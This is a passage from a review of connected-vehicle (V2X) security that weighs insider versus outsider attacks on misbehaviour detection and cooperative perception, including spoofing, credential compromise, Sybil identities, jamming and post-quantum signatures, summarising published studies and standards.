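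The comparison gives good support to the idea that independent observation works better than message checks, at least for this one attack. The perfect precision is less likely to hold on a real street. Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues note that satellite positions can be off by one to five metres among tall buildings, so an honest car could exceed the two-metre tolerance. They also treat roadside units as fully trusted, whereas Monteuuis and colleagues count a traffic light that broadcasts the wrong colour among the possible attackers. Cameras at city junctions also cannot observe cars on country roads.

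5GAA accepts that any detector will make errors and that an attacker who knows the algorithm can stay just below its threshold. Raising the threshold lets more false messages through, while lowering it makes cars discard genuine warnings and accuse honest senders, who may then lose their certificates.

### Reports about other objects

Cooperative perception removes much of what these checks depend on. A status message describes the car that sends it, and that car's successive messages must be consistent. A perception message, called a Collective Perception Message in Europe, lists objects that the sender has detected, such as a pedestrian with no radio, who sends nothing that could contradict the report. A receiver can still reject a pedestrian who moves at 200 km/h, but it cannot treat a sudden appearance as suspicious, because real pedestrians step out from behind vans. Nor can it treat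 an object's absence from the list as a lie when a parked lorry may have blocked the sender's view.

Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues (2021), in *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service*, found 16 attacks on the European draft design for these messages. They rated two as high risk, six as medium and eight as low. In one, the attacker marks an occupied area as free, and the receiver can find out only by coming close enough to detect the object with its own sensors. In another, the attacker copies the details of real objects from other cars' messages and changes only their positions.

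They proposed two checks for such messages. The first tests whether each reported object lies inside the area that the sender's sensors can cover. An attacker can easily defeat it because the sender also declares what its sensors can do. For example, a car whose sensor reaches 100 metres can declare a range of 200 metres and report an object at 190 metres. The second check compares two senders. If an object lies where both A and B should see it and only A reports it, either A has invented it or B has left it out, so the receiver should become more suspicious of both.

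Their recommendations to standards bodies follow from the weaknesses of these checks:

- Specify detectors for perception messages, and make the format for misbehaviour reports flexible enough to carry their results.
- Study how much duplication to allow. The European design drops repeated reports of the same object when the radio channel is busy, but the second check needs those repeats.
- Set rules for comparing status messages with perception messages. The two arrive at different times, and a car at 30 metres per second moves nine metres in 0.3 seconds, so every receiver would need the same method of predicting motion. They also suggest certifying a car's sensor capabilities, so that it can no longer overstate them.
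- Standardise checks on the sensors themselves, because an outsider who blinds an honest car's sensors can make that car look like the liar.

The 2021 study assessed risks on paper and did not measure detection rates. Its risk ratings are fairly optimistic because they assume that receivers apply the suggested defences and that enough honest cars are nearby for comparison. The study covers finished object lists, as in late fusion. Feature maps from intermediate fusion contain no object list for a receiver to check, and researchers have developed separate defences for them.

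### Standards since 2021

The study came out while ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, was drafting its rules for misbehaviour detection. ETSI's *Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection* (2020) had covered possible checks on status messages in one annex and on perception messages in another. The perception annex ended with a list of open issues. The draft standard that followed specified detectors for status messages and event warnings but left perception messages to a future version.

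Standards bodies then covered the sharing of detected objects and the reporting of misbehaviour in separate documents. The American engineering body SAE International published *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022) first, and Europe followed in June 2023 with ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023). ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2023) specifies how a car reports what it has detected to a central misbehaviour authority, and ETSI's *Conformance test specifications for ITS Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2024) added tests of whether devices do this correctly. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) gives the United States a common report format.

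The reporting standards let cars of different makes send evidence in a form that an authority can compare. They support the later investigation, and a car can comply with them while still showing its driver the warning it reports as suspect. The European standard is still changing, and ETSI issued a new edition, *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026), in January.

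## The view that outsiders can also corrupt trusted vehicles

An outsider can make a trusted vehicle send false data by spoofing one of its sensors. The vehicle's software then signs the wrong data, and the signature is as valid as an insider's. An attacker who can do this from the roadside needs no credentials, and can do more than an outsider who only jams the channel. A misbehaviour report identifies the sender of a suspicious message, which helps if whoever controls the vehicle falsified the data, but it doesn't identify an outsider who spoofed the sensor.

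Zhang and colleagues left false satellite and LiDAR signals out of their study because they wanted to examine the weaknesses that cooperative perception adds, and they describe these signals as general threats to connected vehicles. Critics of using membership as the main distinction between attackers can answer that cooperation changes the consequences of these attacks, because a deceived car now misleads its neighbours as well as itself.

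### False satellite positions

A car works out the position in its status messages from satellite signals, which are very weak at ground level. An attacker can override them with a stronger counterfeit, which is called spoofing. Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, tried this on commercial V2X equipment with an inexpensive radio transmitter. They sent counterfeit GPS signals for journeys at 90, 145 and 200 km/h to an on-board unit whose software they had not altered. The unit put the false position and speed into its status messages, and a roadside unit accepted them without raising an alarm.

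The false data included accelerations close to 20 metres per second squared, about twice what an ordinary car reaches in emergency braking, and a simple plausibility check would have rejected them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of missing checks in this equipment than of the limits of checking.

The deceived car is best placed to detect false satellite signals. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes methods that compare the car's satellite position with the movement its cameras and other sensors record. Other cars' sensors can also expose the error, but *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) notes that bad weather or buildings can obstruct them. Europe's Galileo satellites offer a service that authenticates their signals, but Jiménez and colleagues say its use in V2X is at a very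 early stage.

A wrong position does more damage in cooperative perception because the receiver uses the sender's position and heading to place every object the sender has detected. A one-metre error in the sender's position shifts all of these objects by one metre, and an error in heading shifts distant objects more than near ones.

In *AdvGPS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) searched for the most harmful errors that would still pass as ordinary GPS inaccuracy. They limited the errors to real-world averages of 1.118 metres horizontally, 1.395 metres in height and 0.141 degrees in heading. They measured the effect in average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a detector for finding real objects without reporting false ones. V2X-ViT, one model that combines data shared between vehicles, scored 0.928 with correct positions and 0.433 with the chosen errors, which was worse than the 0.557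 scored by a vehicle using only its own sensors.

This was a simulation in which the researchers changed the position data directly and transmitted no signals. Their method also used the vehicles' LiDAR scans, which someone at the roadside would not normally have. An outsider could more realistically cause random errors of the same size, which reduced the score to 0.589 and removed nearly all the benefit of cooperation. Ordinary GPS inaccuracy might have the same effect.

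Attackers can also deceive LiDAR and radar. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars' perception, covers laser and radio signals that inject false data into these sensors. If such signals make a cooperating car detect an object that isn't there, the car can report the object to its neighbours.

### An object that makes an honest vehicle look dishonest

Defences for cooperative perception often compare reports from several vehicles and give less weight to a vehicle that disagrees with the rest. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn these defences against an honest vehicle. The attack, TrustFlip, uses a physical object that one vehicle's LiDAR misses and other vehicles' LiDAR detects. The attacker controls no participating vehicle and sends no messages.

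Suppose car A is directly behind the object, while B and C see it from the side. B and C report a vehicle, and A reports an empty road. All three report honestly, but the defence treats A as the source of the disagreement and reduces or discards its data. The receiver then also loses A's view of places that only A can see.

Such an object is difficult to design because A, B and C often see some of the same surfaces, so changing a surface to hide the object from A can also hide it from B. The targeted vehicle missed an ordinary box optimised for both aims 73% of the time, but the others detected it only 37% of the time. Shapes that already look different from different sides worked better, including a car with an altered rear and a pair of parallel boards. Laser pulses from directly behind pass between the boards, while pulses from the side hit a surface about as long as a car.

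Liu and colleagues tested the attack on two datasets. OPV2V provided 430 simulated scenarios with two to five cooperating vehicles. V2X-Real contains LiDAR recordings of real traffic, to which they added the reflections their objects would produce. They used four perception models and four defences (CAD, MATE, LUCIA and MADE). The table gives results for the car with the altered rear. "Penalised" means that the defence marked the honest vehicle as malicious or cut its trust below a set level.

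| Defence and data | Penalised, ordinary car | Penalised, altered car | Average precision, ordinary car | Average precision, altered car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, simulated | 12.9% | 87.8% | 87.1% | 83.0% |
| MATE, real recordings | 27.8% | 55.2% | 90.1% | 87.0% |
| MADE, simulated | 9.9% | 52.1% | 87.4% | 81.6% |
| LUCIA, simulated | 31.7% | 32.9% | 80.8% | 74.8% |

The highest rate, 87.76%, comes from MATE with the PointPillars detector. With the PIXOR detector, the rate was 42.9%, compared with 19.7% for an ordinary car. The largest loss of average precision, 6.0 points, comes from LUCIA, which penalised the honest vehicle hardly more often than before. That loss probably occurred because the altered car was harder to detect, so it is weak evidence that wrongly penalising an honest vehicle causes harm.

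The parallel boards led CAD, the defence that Zhang and colleagues developed, to report a conflict at the object's location in about 51% of frames. This result does not show whether CAD attributed the conflict to the right vehicle. None of the four defences permanently removes a vehicle. Excluding the targeted vehicle from every frame of ordinary traffic reduced average precision by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the perception model.

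The physical evidence covers only the first step of the attack. The researchers built two full-size objects by hand, parked them on a closed road and scanned them with a real LiDAR. PointPillars missed both from behind and detected both from the side. These objects had only the basic shapes. The researchers reproduced the computer-refined shapes only as 3D prints at 1:35 scale. They did not run the whole attack with moving vehicles.

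### Why sensitive defences blame honest vehicles

Liu and colleagues describe a dilemma between sensitivity and attribution. If a defence penalises any vehicle that disagrees with the others about one object, it can catch an insider who conceals a single pedestrian, but it also penalises an honest vehicle that fails to detect one. If the defence waits for five disputed objects, TrustFlip no longer works, but the defence also misses the insider who conceals only one pedestrian.

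A fifth defence, ROBOSAC, is of the second kind. It compares complete sets of detections, so one disputed object rarely changes its decision, and TrustFlip had little effect on it. But in later tests by the same team, ROBOSAC caught only about 4% of attackers who used altered feature maps to conceal one object. LUCIA involves a similar trade-off. Averaging its feature maps over larger areas made it wrongly flag honest vehicles less often, but only because this discarded detail that could reveal false data.

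The researchers propose a partial remedy, TrustReflect, in which each vehicle also runs the defence on its own perception. If its view of a region conflicts with the others', it marks that region as uncertain in its messages, and receivers ignore the region when they calculate trust. This reduced the share of cases in which MATE penalised the honest vehicle from 87.8% to 28.6%, still more than twice the original rate for an ordinary car. For MADE, the share fell from 52.1% to 9.2%.

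TrustReflect also gives insiders a new way to excuse omissions. An insider could leave out a real pedestrian, mark the place as uncertain and keep its trust score. It cannot use the same method to insert a false object, because receivers discard data from the marked region. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish honest reports of uncertainty from malicious ones.

### Faults that look like lies

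An honest vehicle can also be mistaken for a misbehaving one when no attacker is present. Redmill and Srinivasan (2025), in *Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning*, simulated a defence that compares vehicles' overlapping views. The defence could detect a sender whose position was wrong by more than about 0.4 metres, so a car could meet USDOT's 1.5-metre accuracy requirement and still appear to be misbehaving. Once a vehicle's trust score falls below a threshold, the defence permanently classifies it as misbehaving.

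Their defence also raised false alarms about honest vehicles at a busy junction, which the researchers attribute to object detection errors. When the defence had only one honest vehicle and one faulty one to compare, its result was often inconclusive.

Faults and attacks may still follow different patterns over time. In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that an honest detector's errors were mostly brief and mostly involved objects more than 50 metres away. An attacker who wants to cause a crash has to falsify a nearby object for longer. The paper's trust estimator, SABER, therefore looks for repeated disagreement about the same nearby object. In scenes where vehicles shared feature maps, SABER flagged 1.3% of honest vehicles before any attack had begun, compared with about 28% for MATE and about 27% for LUCIA.

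This is a large improvement for ordinary faults, but TrustFlip makes an honest vehicle disagree repeatedly about one nearby object, which is the pattern SABER is designed to detect. SABER also keeps a separate score for each disputed object, and the lowest score limits the vehicle's trust, so many correct reports about other objects would not clear an honest vehicle. The team tested SABER only against forged messages, so its performance against TrustFlip is unknown, though its design gives reason to expect that it would blame honest vehicles.

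### Are these attacks only local?

The usual reply to this view is that an outsider has to be physically near the target. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) contrasts an insider's false data with physical attacks, which can endanger the attacker or require them to be near the target. Attackers who spoof satellite signals often need to know the target's location, route and destination, according to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*.

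Distance alone does not separate insiders from outsiders very clearly. Jiménez and colleagues calculated that their transmitter would have a maximum range of roughly 91 to 547 metres, depending on conditions. An insider with one V2X radio is also limited by the radio's range, which is up to 800 metres for Volkswagen's system. A deceived car 500 metres from the transmitter could broadcast its false position another 800 metres, so the error might reach a receiver 1.3 km from the attacker. The calculation is uncertain, and the experiment involved a single on-board unit.

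The reply is much stronger against TrustFlip. The attacker has to keep the object in front of one chosen vehicle, for example by towing it in the same lane. Small aiming errors matter little, since random heading errors of up to 10 degrees reduced the rate for MATE only from 87.8% to 85.7%. But the attacker also needs to know the perception model and the defence in detail beforehand. The easiest way to learn these details may be to own a participating car, in which case the attacker is not entirely an outsider.

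Outsiders are also limited in scale. A malicious software update can corrupt cars in many cities at once, whereas a transmitter or a shaped object affects only nearby traffic. This limit does not matter to an attacker who wants to cause one crash at one junction.

An outsider's physical presence also does little to help investigators identify them through the credential system. A witness or camera might identify the person with the transmitter, but the certificate on the false message belongs to the deceived car. If the authorities rely on that certificate, they will investigate the car's owner. Revoking the certificate would remove an honest vehicle and leave the attacker free to deceive another.

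## How hard it is to become a trusted participant

The designers of credential systems expect few insiders because they think valid credentials are hard to get. The difficulty depends on the route an attacker takes, and the evidence is much better for some routes than for others.

The radio itself is easy to get, because most equipped European cars transmit on a variant of Wi-Fi. In the 30 October talk *All Cars Are Broadcasting*, Misell (2026) notes that anyone with an ESP32, a cheap mass-market Wi-Fi chip, can send and receive the messages, as the crowd-sourced map OpenTrafficMap has demonstrated. RevSpace's *Its-g5*, a page on a Dutch hobbyists' wiki, describes how to receive live messages with a standard development board. TROOPERS's *V2X Wardriving*, a conference talk from June 2026, covers another team's study of Europe's cars and roadside equipment using off-the-shelf parts. A receiving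 car should still discard any message without a valid signature, so keeping such transmitters out depends entirely on the credentials.

### Buying a car and altering it

The simplest way to become a trusted participant is to buy an equipped car, new or used. The manufacturer has already enrolled it, so the buyer avoids the checks that a company faces when it registers a new device. The car's radio also has to work where the attacker wants to use it. Staff of Norway's road administration told Wille and colleagues that, until recently, a geographical restriction kept Volkswagen's radios from operating there.

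The owner then has to get false data signed. This does not require the car's private key, because the V2X unit signs the messages that the car's software produces. The safeguards that prevent this are therefore those that stop an owner from changing that software or its inputs.

In Europe, the main specification for these safeguards is the protection profile from the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium. A protection profile is a list of security requirements under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which independent laboratories evaluate products. This one includes requirements for access control, software updates, enrolment and protection against replayed messages. It sets no security requirements for the applications that use the unit, and these may run on other computers in the vehicle.

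If the program that decides whether the car has broken down runs on one of those other computers, an owner can alter it to trigger a false breakdown report. A fully certified V2X unit, working correctly, will then sign and send that report. Checks on the content might stop it, but the profile covers plausibility checks and misbehaviour detection in add-on packages, not in its core requirements.

The consortium wrote the profile for early services that warn drivers and for other services without relevant safety risks. A unit whose messages made other cars brake would presumably need stricter rules.

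There is little evidence on how much work altering a car takes. Most research on data fabrication, including that of Zhang and colleagues, assumes the attacker already controls a car, so it measures what an altered car can do. A reasonable guess is that an attacker needs some specialist skill and enough money to buy a used car. Each car provides only one insider, the purchase leaves a record, and the authorities can trace the messages to a device.

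### Taking over cars remotely

A remote attacker needs a flaw in an internet-connected part of the car and a path from there to the software that feeds the V2X unit. Manufacturers can block this by separating the car's internal networks and having each car check the manufacturer's signature on every update.

In the best-known demonstration, in 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The case shows that one flaw can expose many models at once. It is weak evidence of how hard the same attack would be today, because the Jeep had no V2X radio and carmakers have had a decade to learn from it.

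Roughly nine in ten equipped cars in Europe seem to come from one manufacturer, so a single malicious update could affect many of them. If one car in 100,000 were dishonest, a fleet of 2.3 million would contain 23 dishonest cars. A malicious update that reached only 1% of the same fleet would create 23,000. An estimate based on dishonest owners, each of whom has to buy and alter a car, leaves out this possibility. Such an attack is much harder than altering one's own car, but it could most quickly push the number of dishonest cars above what the designers assumed.

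### Copying keys out of the hardware

Brecht and colleagues assumed that devices keep their private keys in secure hardware. In a car, this is a hardware security module, a chip that signs data without revealing the key.

The 2026 vehicle profile relies on a hardware security module to manage keys and signatures but treats the module as outside its scope, whether the module is inside the V2X unit or elsewhere in the car. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium sets the module's requirements in a separate profile. The vehicle profile adds a package for secure communication with the module. That link needs protection because someone who could send requests over it might get the module to sign false messages without learning the key.

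The profile also came late. Volkswagen had V2X in cars on the road by 2019, but the consortium issued the first version in October 2023, so many equipped cars are older than the profile. The January 2026 version followed three evaluation reports and three reviews by the certifying body, and still had a placeholder instead of a link to its certificate.

Even certified chips can leak keys. In 2024 the French security company NinjaLab recovered a private key from a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to computers, by measuring its chip's electromagnetic emissions. The key was used with ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature algorithm that V2X also uses. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. The attack required opening the device and using laboratory equipment, and it does not show that any V2X module has the same flaw.

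A thief who copies only the keys of a car's pseudonym certificates soon has to steal new ones, because the certificates expire, but one who also copies the enrolment key can request new certificates until the authorities expel the car. Manufacturers cannot easily adapt or replace the module once a car is on the road, according to Twardokus, Bindel and colleagues in *When Cryptography Needs a Hand*. A serious flaw in the module could therefore last as long as the car.

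### Weak certification and test modes

An attacker can choose which device to attack, so the weakest approved model matters more than the average one. Wille and colleagues report that Level 0 of Europe's trust list requires participants only to declare their own compliance, while Levels 1 and 2 involve an assurance process. 5GAA's draft policy for North America has sections on identity checks for root authorities, the organisations that register devices and the devices themselves, but it remains a proposal.

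A test mode can also make a device easier to attack after certification. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Feature specific Threat, Vulnerability and Risk Analysis* (May 2026) examines a planned mode that would let workshops, vehicle inspectors and other authorised bodies test V2X units in cars already in use. In one test, the tester requests a list of the objects the car's sensors detect, possibly in a staged scene, and compares it with the objects actually there.

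Test mode has to use the same interfaces and radio frequencies as normal operation because it tests them. ETSI is mainly concerned that an attacker could switch every car in an area into test mode, taking them out of normal operation. Test messages could also leak into ordinary traffic.

In another of ETSI's scenarios, an unauthorised user inserts a self-generated root certificate into a car, which might then accept an unauthorised tester. If the car also used that root in normal operation, it would accept any message the attacker signed. Other cars would still reject those messages, so only that car would treat the attacker as a trusted participant.

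With only the normal safeguards in place, ETSI rates the impact as high, the likelihood as moderate to high, and the overall risk as major to critical. Its proposed countermeasures include:

- suspending normal operation while a test is under way
- using separate certificate authorities for testing, one of which countersigns every test message
- refusing a test if the car is moving, or if the time or place is wrong
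- testing through a dedicated port with the radio switched off, where possible

These countermeasures would reduce the likelihood to low, but ETSI still rates the remaining risk as major because the impact would not change. ETSI also leaves open which countermeasures should be compulsory. The ratings are expert judgements about a design, and no one has reported an attack of this kind on cars in use.

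### Compromising a supplier

An attacker who controls a supplier may not need any cars, because European enrolment authorities rely on the company's own records for individual units. Someone who could alter those records might register devices that do not exist and request certificates for them. The main safeguard is outside auditing, which can confirm that a company follows sound procedures but is less likely to catch one corrupted record.

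A few companies do much of this work. Wille and colleagues found that Germany's motorway operator and the city of Hamburg had both hired private companies to run their credential systems. The French company Eviden provides the EU root authority. Austria's motorway operator did not want to run its own system for a small number of roadside units, so it signed its messages through one of Volkswagen's systems.

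The concentration is partly hidden in the trust list. TeskaLabs' *The 8th version of the European Certificate Trust List (ECTL) for C-ITS* reports that this release of the Level 0 list added five root certificates, three of which belonged to installations of TeskaLabs' own software. A participant reading the list would see several separate authorities, but a flaw in that software could affect three of them. This shared dependency is a reason for concern, though it does not indicate that anyone has exploited it.

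### Getting an authority onto the trust list

An attacker would gain the most power by controlling a root authority. They could use it to certify their own enrolment and authorisation authorities, which could then issue certificates to any device they chose. Every receiver that trusts the root would accept messages from those devices, so the attacker would not need to buy a car or break a chip.

The safeguard is the admission procedure run by the European policy authority. According to ISO/TC 204, a separate contact point also checks the certificates that applicants submit.

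Misell challenges this safeguard directly. The talk's published abstract promises to explain how members of the audience can get their own root authority onto the EU trust list, and how secure the system is as deployed. Denis Laskov, who writes a newsletter on security, summarised the talk in December. According to Laskov (2026), in *Security analysis & insights into C-ITS standard*, the architecture is acceptable, the problem is its implementation, and the weakest link is the organisations responsible for establishing trust. (C-ITS, for cooperative intelligent transport systems, is the European name for V2X services.)

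How serious this is depends on the level of the list, which Misell's abstract does not specify. Level 0 is meant to admit newcomers based on a self-declaration, since they need somewhere to test. An outsider admitted there could sign messages that test equipment accepts, and the danger would come from any car on public roads that wrongly trusted the test list. At Level 1 or 2, the same result would mean that the assurance process had failed, and the argument that admission keeps the number of insiders small would be much weaker. Level 0 seems more likely because its requirements are so light.

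The European Commission does not appear to have replied publicly. Its trust list website carries a notice that the Commission does not guarantee the accuracy of the data there.

Even being on the right list might not have been enough to reach many cars. An expert at Austria's motorway operator told Wille and colleagues that joining the EU root authority alone would have made no sense at the time. The operator's messages would have been secure, but cars would not have displayed them, because Volkswagen's vehicles trusted Volkswagen's own credential system. A rogue root authority would have had the same problem.

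This protection was a side effect of slow deployment, and it weakens as the systems join up. The Austrian expert hoped that Volkswagen would soon move to the European trust model, so that all participants could trust one another. Each car that moves to that model gains access to more honest warnings, but is also exposed to every mistake made in admitting authorities.

### One device posing as many vehicles

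Most of these routes give the attacker one device, but a device that holds several valid certificates can sign one message as car A and the next as car B. The size of this Sybil attack depends on how many certificates are valid at the same time.

The American design gives each car at least 20 certificates for the same week. An earlier version of the European certificate policy allowed up to 100 per device, according to a message quoting it in *wish list for CAs for vehicular networks*, an Internet Engineering Task Force email discussion.

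Either figure is large compared with the number of honest witnesses. In the motorway simulation by Raya and colleagues, a car heard from an average of 17 others before it reached the icy patch, so an attacker with 20 identities could outnumber them.

The radio channel and the receiver's computer might not stop a larger attack either. A hundred invented cars, each sending ten messages a second, would produce 1,000 a second, and ETSI requires a device to handle 2,000. A burst that size from one spot would be conspicuous, but an attacker would need only a handful of identities to outvote a few witnesses.

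The authorities refuse to issue a second set of certificates for the same week, and the first set expires, so the attacker needs more devices to accumulate identities. Cameras and radar also cannot detect invented cars, so a receiver with a clear view of their supposed positions can notice that nothing is there. Giving every certificate its own five-minute slot, an option Brecht and colleagues rejected, would nearly eliminate the problem.

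These limits assume that the authorities are honest. A rogue authority could ignore the cap and certify as many invented vehicles as it liked.

### If someone could forge signatures

All of these routes involve getting hold of credentials. If someone broke the signature algorithm itself, no credentials would be necessary.

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to calculate a car's private key from its public key. Cars broadcast their certificates, which contain their public keys or let receivers derive them, so an attacker at the roadside could record a certificate, calculate the private key and sign messages as that car. Calculating an authority's private key would be worse, because the attacker could then issue certificates. ETSI rates the risk as critical once such a computer exists. It assumes that attackers could rent quantum computing over the internet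 and so would not need their own quantum computer.

Signature algorithms that resist quantum computers already exist, but their signatures are much larger. A receiver needs the signature on the message, the sender's public key, and the authority's signature on that key. Twardokus and colleagues calculated the total size of a signed status message that carries all three, and ETSI judged whether each algorithm suits Europe's Wi-Fi-based radio link:

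| Algorithm | One signature, bytes | Complete message, bytes | ETSI's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA (in use now) | 64 | 350 | – |
| Falcon-512 | 666 | 2,435 | Marginal |
| ML-DSA-44 (Dilithium) | 2,420 | 6,310 | Unsuitable |
| SLH-DSA-128s (Sphincs+) | 7,856 | 15,844 | Unsuitable |

The Wi-Fi-based link allows at most 2,304 bytes in one transmission, and even Falcon exceeds that limit by 131 bytes. Falcon was also still a draft standard when ETSI published its report, and it is difficult to implement securely. The cellular link that China uses has a practical limit of 437 bytes, less than the size of a single Falcon signature. Larger messages also get lost more often, which shortens the range at which cars can rely on them.

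Twardokus and colleagues propose a compromise in which the authority signs each car's certificate with a quantum-resistant algorithm, while the car still signs nearly all of its messages with ECDSA. An attacker can then no longer forge certificates and has to break an individual car's key before the car stops using it. The design shortens the time a car uses each key from a week to five minutes. It should hold against early quantum computers that need hours or days to break a key, but would fail against one that needed seconds.

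The scheme makes room for the larger certificates by sending them less often, since more than 90% of certificate transmissions went to cars that already had them. In tests that included radios in moving vehicles on real roads, it added an average of 0.39 milliseconds per message. It works only on the Wi-Fi-based link.

ETSI similarly wants the authorities to move to quantum-resistant signatures first, and considers a hybrid possible in which cars keep their present algorithm for a while. It argues against waiting for an ideal algorithm, but does not recommend a particular one in its report. The 2022 edition of the American security standard relied on elliptic curves alone. The move is therefore at the stage of studies and prototypes.

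Advances in mathematics could also break today's signatures without a quantum computer. ETSI treats every cryptographic algorithm as having a finite lifetime that depends on such advances and on computing power.

If that happened to ECDSA, Twardokus and colleagues' compromise would help only if breaking a key still took longer than five minutes. Cars already sold would also be a problem for manufacturers. Twardokus and colleagues put a car's lifetime at 12 to 15 years, so one sold in 2024 may still be on the road in 2039 with a security module designed for the old algorithm.

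## What an insider can do that an outsider cannot

Anyone can buy a transmitter, but valid credentials take effort to obtain. That effort is worthwhile for an attacker only if credentials allow something an outsider cannot do. Testing both kinds of attacker against the same system would show whether they do.

Suppose a car approaches a junction and shares feature maps with nearby cars. Its own LiDAR detects a cyclist ahead, but only a second car, waiting in the side street, can detect a pedestrian behind a parked van. A nearby attacker has either a transmitter without credentials or a registered third car.

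### What an outsider can do to the channel

An outsider can stop messages from arriving. *Denial-of-Service Attacks on C-V2X Networks* (2020) distinguishes flat jamming, which spreads noise evenly across the channel, from smart jamming, in which the attacker listens for transmissions and jams only the parts of the channel in use. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact* (2026) cites evidence that in dense traffic a crude attacker does nearly as much damage as a sophisticated one, because the channel is already crowded. It also cites an attack by Twardokus and Rahbari that cut message delivery to a chosen target by 90%, and one by Tine and colleagues that did the same by overloading the receiver's computer instead of its radio.

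*Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* (2017) treats all these methods as one attack because each leaves the car without usable messages, either because they don't arrive or because the car cannot verify them in time. Digital signatures prevent outsiders from carrying out more ambitious attacks.

Some research on feature maps does not clearly separate insiders from outsiders. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes an attacker on a participant's communication link and claims that message signing cannot stop this attacker. That is true only if the attacker reaches the data before the car signs it, for example through the car's internal wiring, because any later change breaks the signature.

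Experiments on jamming cooperative perception are small. In *Edge-Assisted Collaborative Perception Against Jamming and Interference in Vehicular Networks*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues used LiDAR sensors and a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, to detect ten vehicles in a space of 8.5 by 4 metres. Under a smart jammer, their countermeasure achieved 22.4% higher accuracy than a benchmark method. Jamming therefore reduces accuracy, but a system can recover some of the loss.

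### The argument that jamming leaves a car with the truth

Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025), in *From Threat to Trust*, argue that jamming is a much weaker attack than false data from an insider. Their argument is easy to follow in the formula for cooperative perception. A jammer can at most delete every term that comes from another car, which leaves only the receiving car's own data V:

y = g( f(V) )

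Under jamming, the car detects fewer objects at shorter range, but Wang and colleagues point out that "the results remain truthful". At the junction, the car loses the pedestrian and keeps the cyclist, but the jammer cannot choose to hide only one object. An insider can erase just the cyclist, or add a lorry that does not exist, while leaving the rest of the car's list correct.

The argument is right about control but weaker on harm. A truthful list can still be dangerously incomplete, and both attacks have the same result for the pedestrian behind the van. Wang and colleagues could reply that a jammed car might at least notice the silence and slow down, whereas a deceived car has no reason to. That reply holds where most cars have radios, but where few do, silence is normal, and a car would have to measure the interference directly to know that someone was jamming it.

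Jamming can also leave a car worse off than if it had never used messages. In cooperative adaptive cruise control, a car can follow another closely because it learns by message as soon as the leader brakes. If the messages stop, the car falls back on conventional cruise control, using its own sensors. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact* cites findings that a line of cars then loses string stability, meaning that small changes in speed grow from one car to the next, and that this measurably worsens safety. A car that was following half a second behind its leader still has accurate sensors, but too little time to react to what they detect.

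Partial interference is another possible weakness, since it might damage shared data without blocking it. *Learning for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Cooperative Perception under Lossy Communication* (2022) found that three intermediate-fusion models detected objects less well when feature maps arrived damaged. The survey *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested the model Where2comm after replacing parts of the shared maps with random noise. Where2comm scored 44.3% on a simulated dataset, a 37.2% decrease, and 47.9% on another, an 18.9% decrease.

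These experiments probably overstate what a jammer can do. A damaged message fails its signature check, so a receiver that follows the rules discards it and never passes the noise to its perception model. The receiver is then missing data, which Wang, Liu and colleagues found can be nearly harmless. When they replaced one sender's feature map with zeros on the real recordings in V2X-Real, average precision changed by at most 0.011. When the same sender transmitted false data, one system's score fell from 0.744 to 0.290. This is strong evidence that false data does more harm than missing data, although losing that sender's data may have had little effect partly because the data had added little.

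Wang, Muller and colleagues also discount outsiders who spoof sensors. They describe attacks on sensor hardware as specific to one brand or manufacturer, and say AdvGPS does only marginally more damage than random noise. For V2X-ViT, the difference was larger.

An insider can also attack availability. In *CP-FREEZER*, Wang, Song and colleagues study attacks that aim to delay the receiver's cooperative perception results. Credentials therefore give an attacker more options, and the attacker can still jam communications as an outsider would.

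### How false data enters each kind of fusion

An insider leaves every term of the formula in place and changes one of them:

y′ = g( f(V), f(A) + δ, f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ) )

V is the receiving car's sensor data, A is the attacker's, and the Xs are the honest cars'. The data is processed by f before sharing and by g after. δ is the change the attacker makes to its own data before signing it, and y′ is the resulting list of objects. If δ is zero, y′ is the ordinary list y.

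Zhang and colleagues treat the attack as a search for the best δ. A function I(y′) measures how well the result y′ meets the attacker's goal, such as making the road look empty where there is a cyclist. The attacker maximises this function within constraints C(δ) that keep the data looking normal. The difficulty of this search depends on what the cars share.

Under late fusion, the attacker can fake an object by adding a box to its list. Hiding an object is much harder, because leaving a pedestrian off one list achieves nothing if an honest car includes the pedestrian on another. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* describes how the attacker can instead shift the object's apparent position. When several boxes overlap, the receiver keeps only one, so a false box slightly to one side can displace the correct one.

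Under early fusion, the attacker has to fabricate laser points. To add a fake car, it calculates where its own laser pulses would have landed if a car had been there. Deleting its own points is not enough to hide a real car, because the honest cars' points remain in the merged cloud. Zhang and colleagues therefore covered the real car with points from an invented shape that the detector does not recognise as a vehicle.

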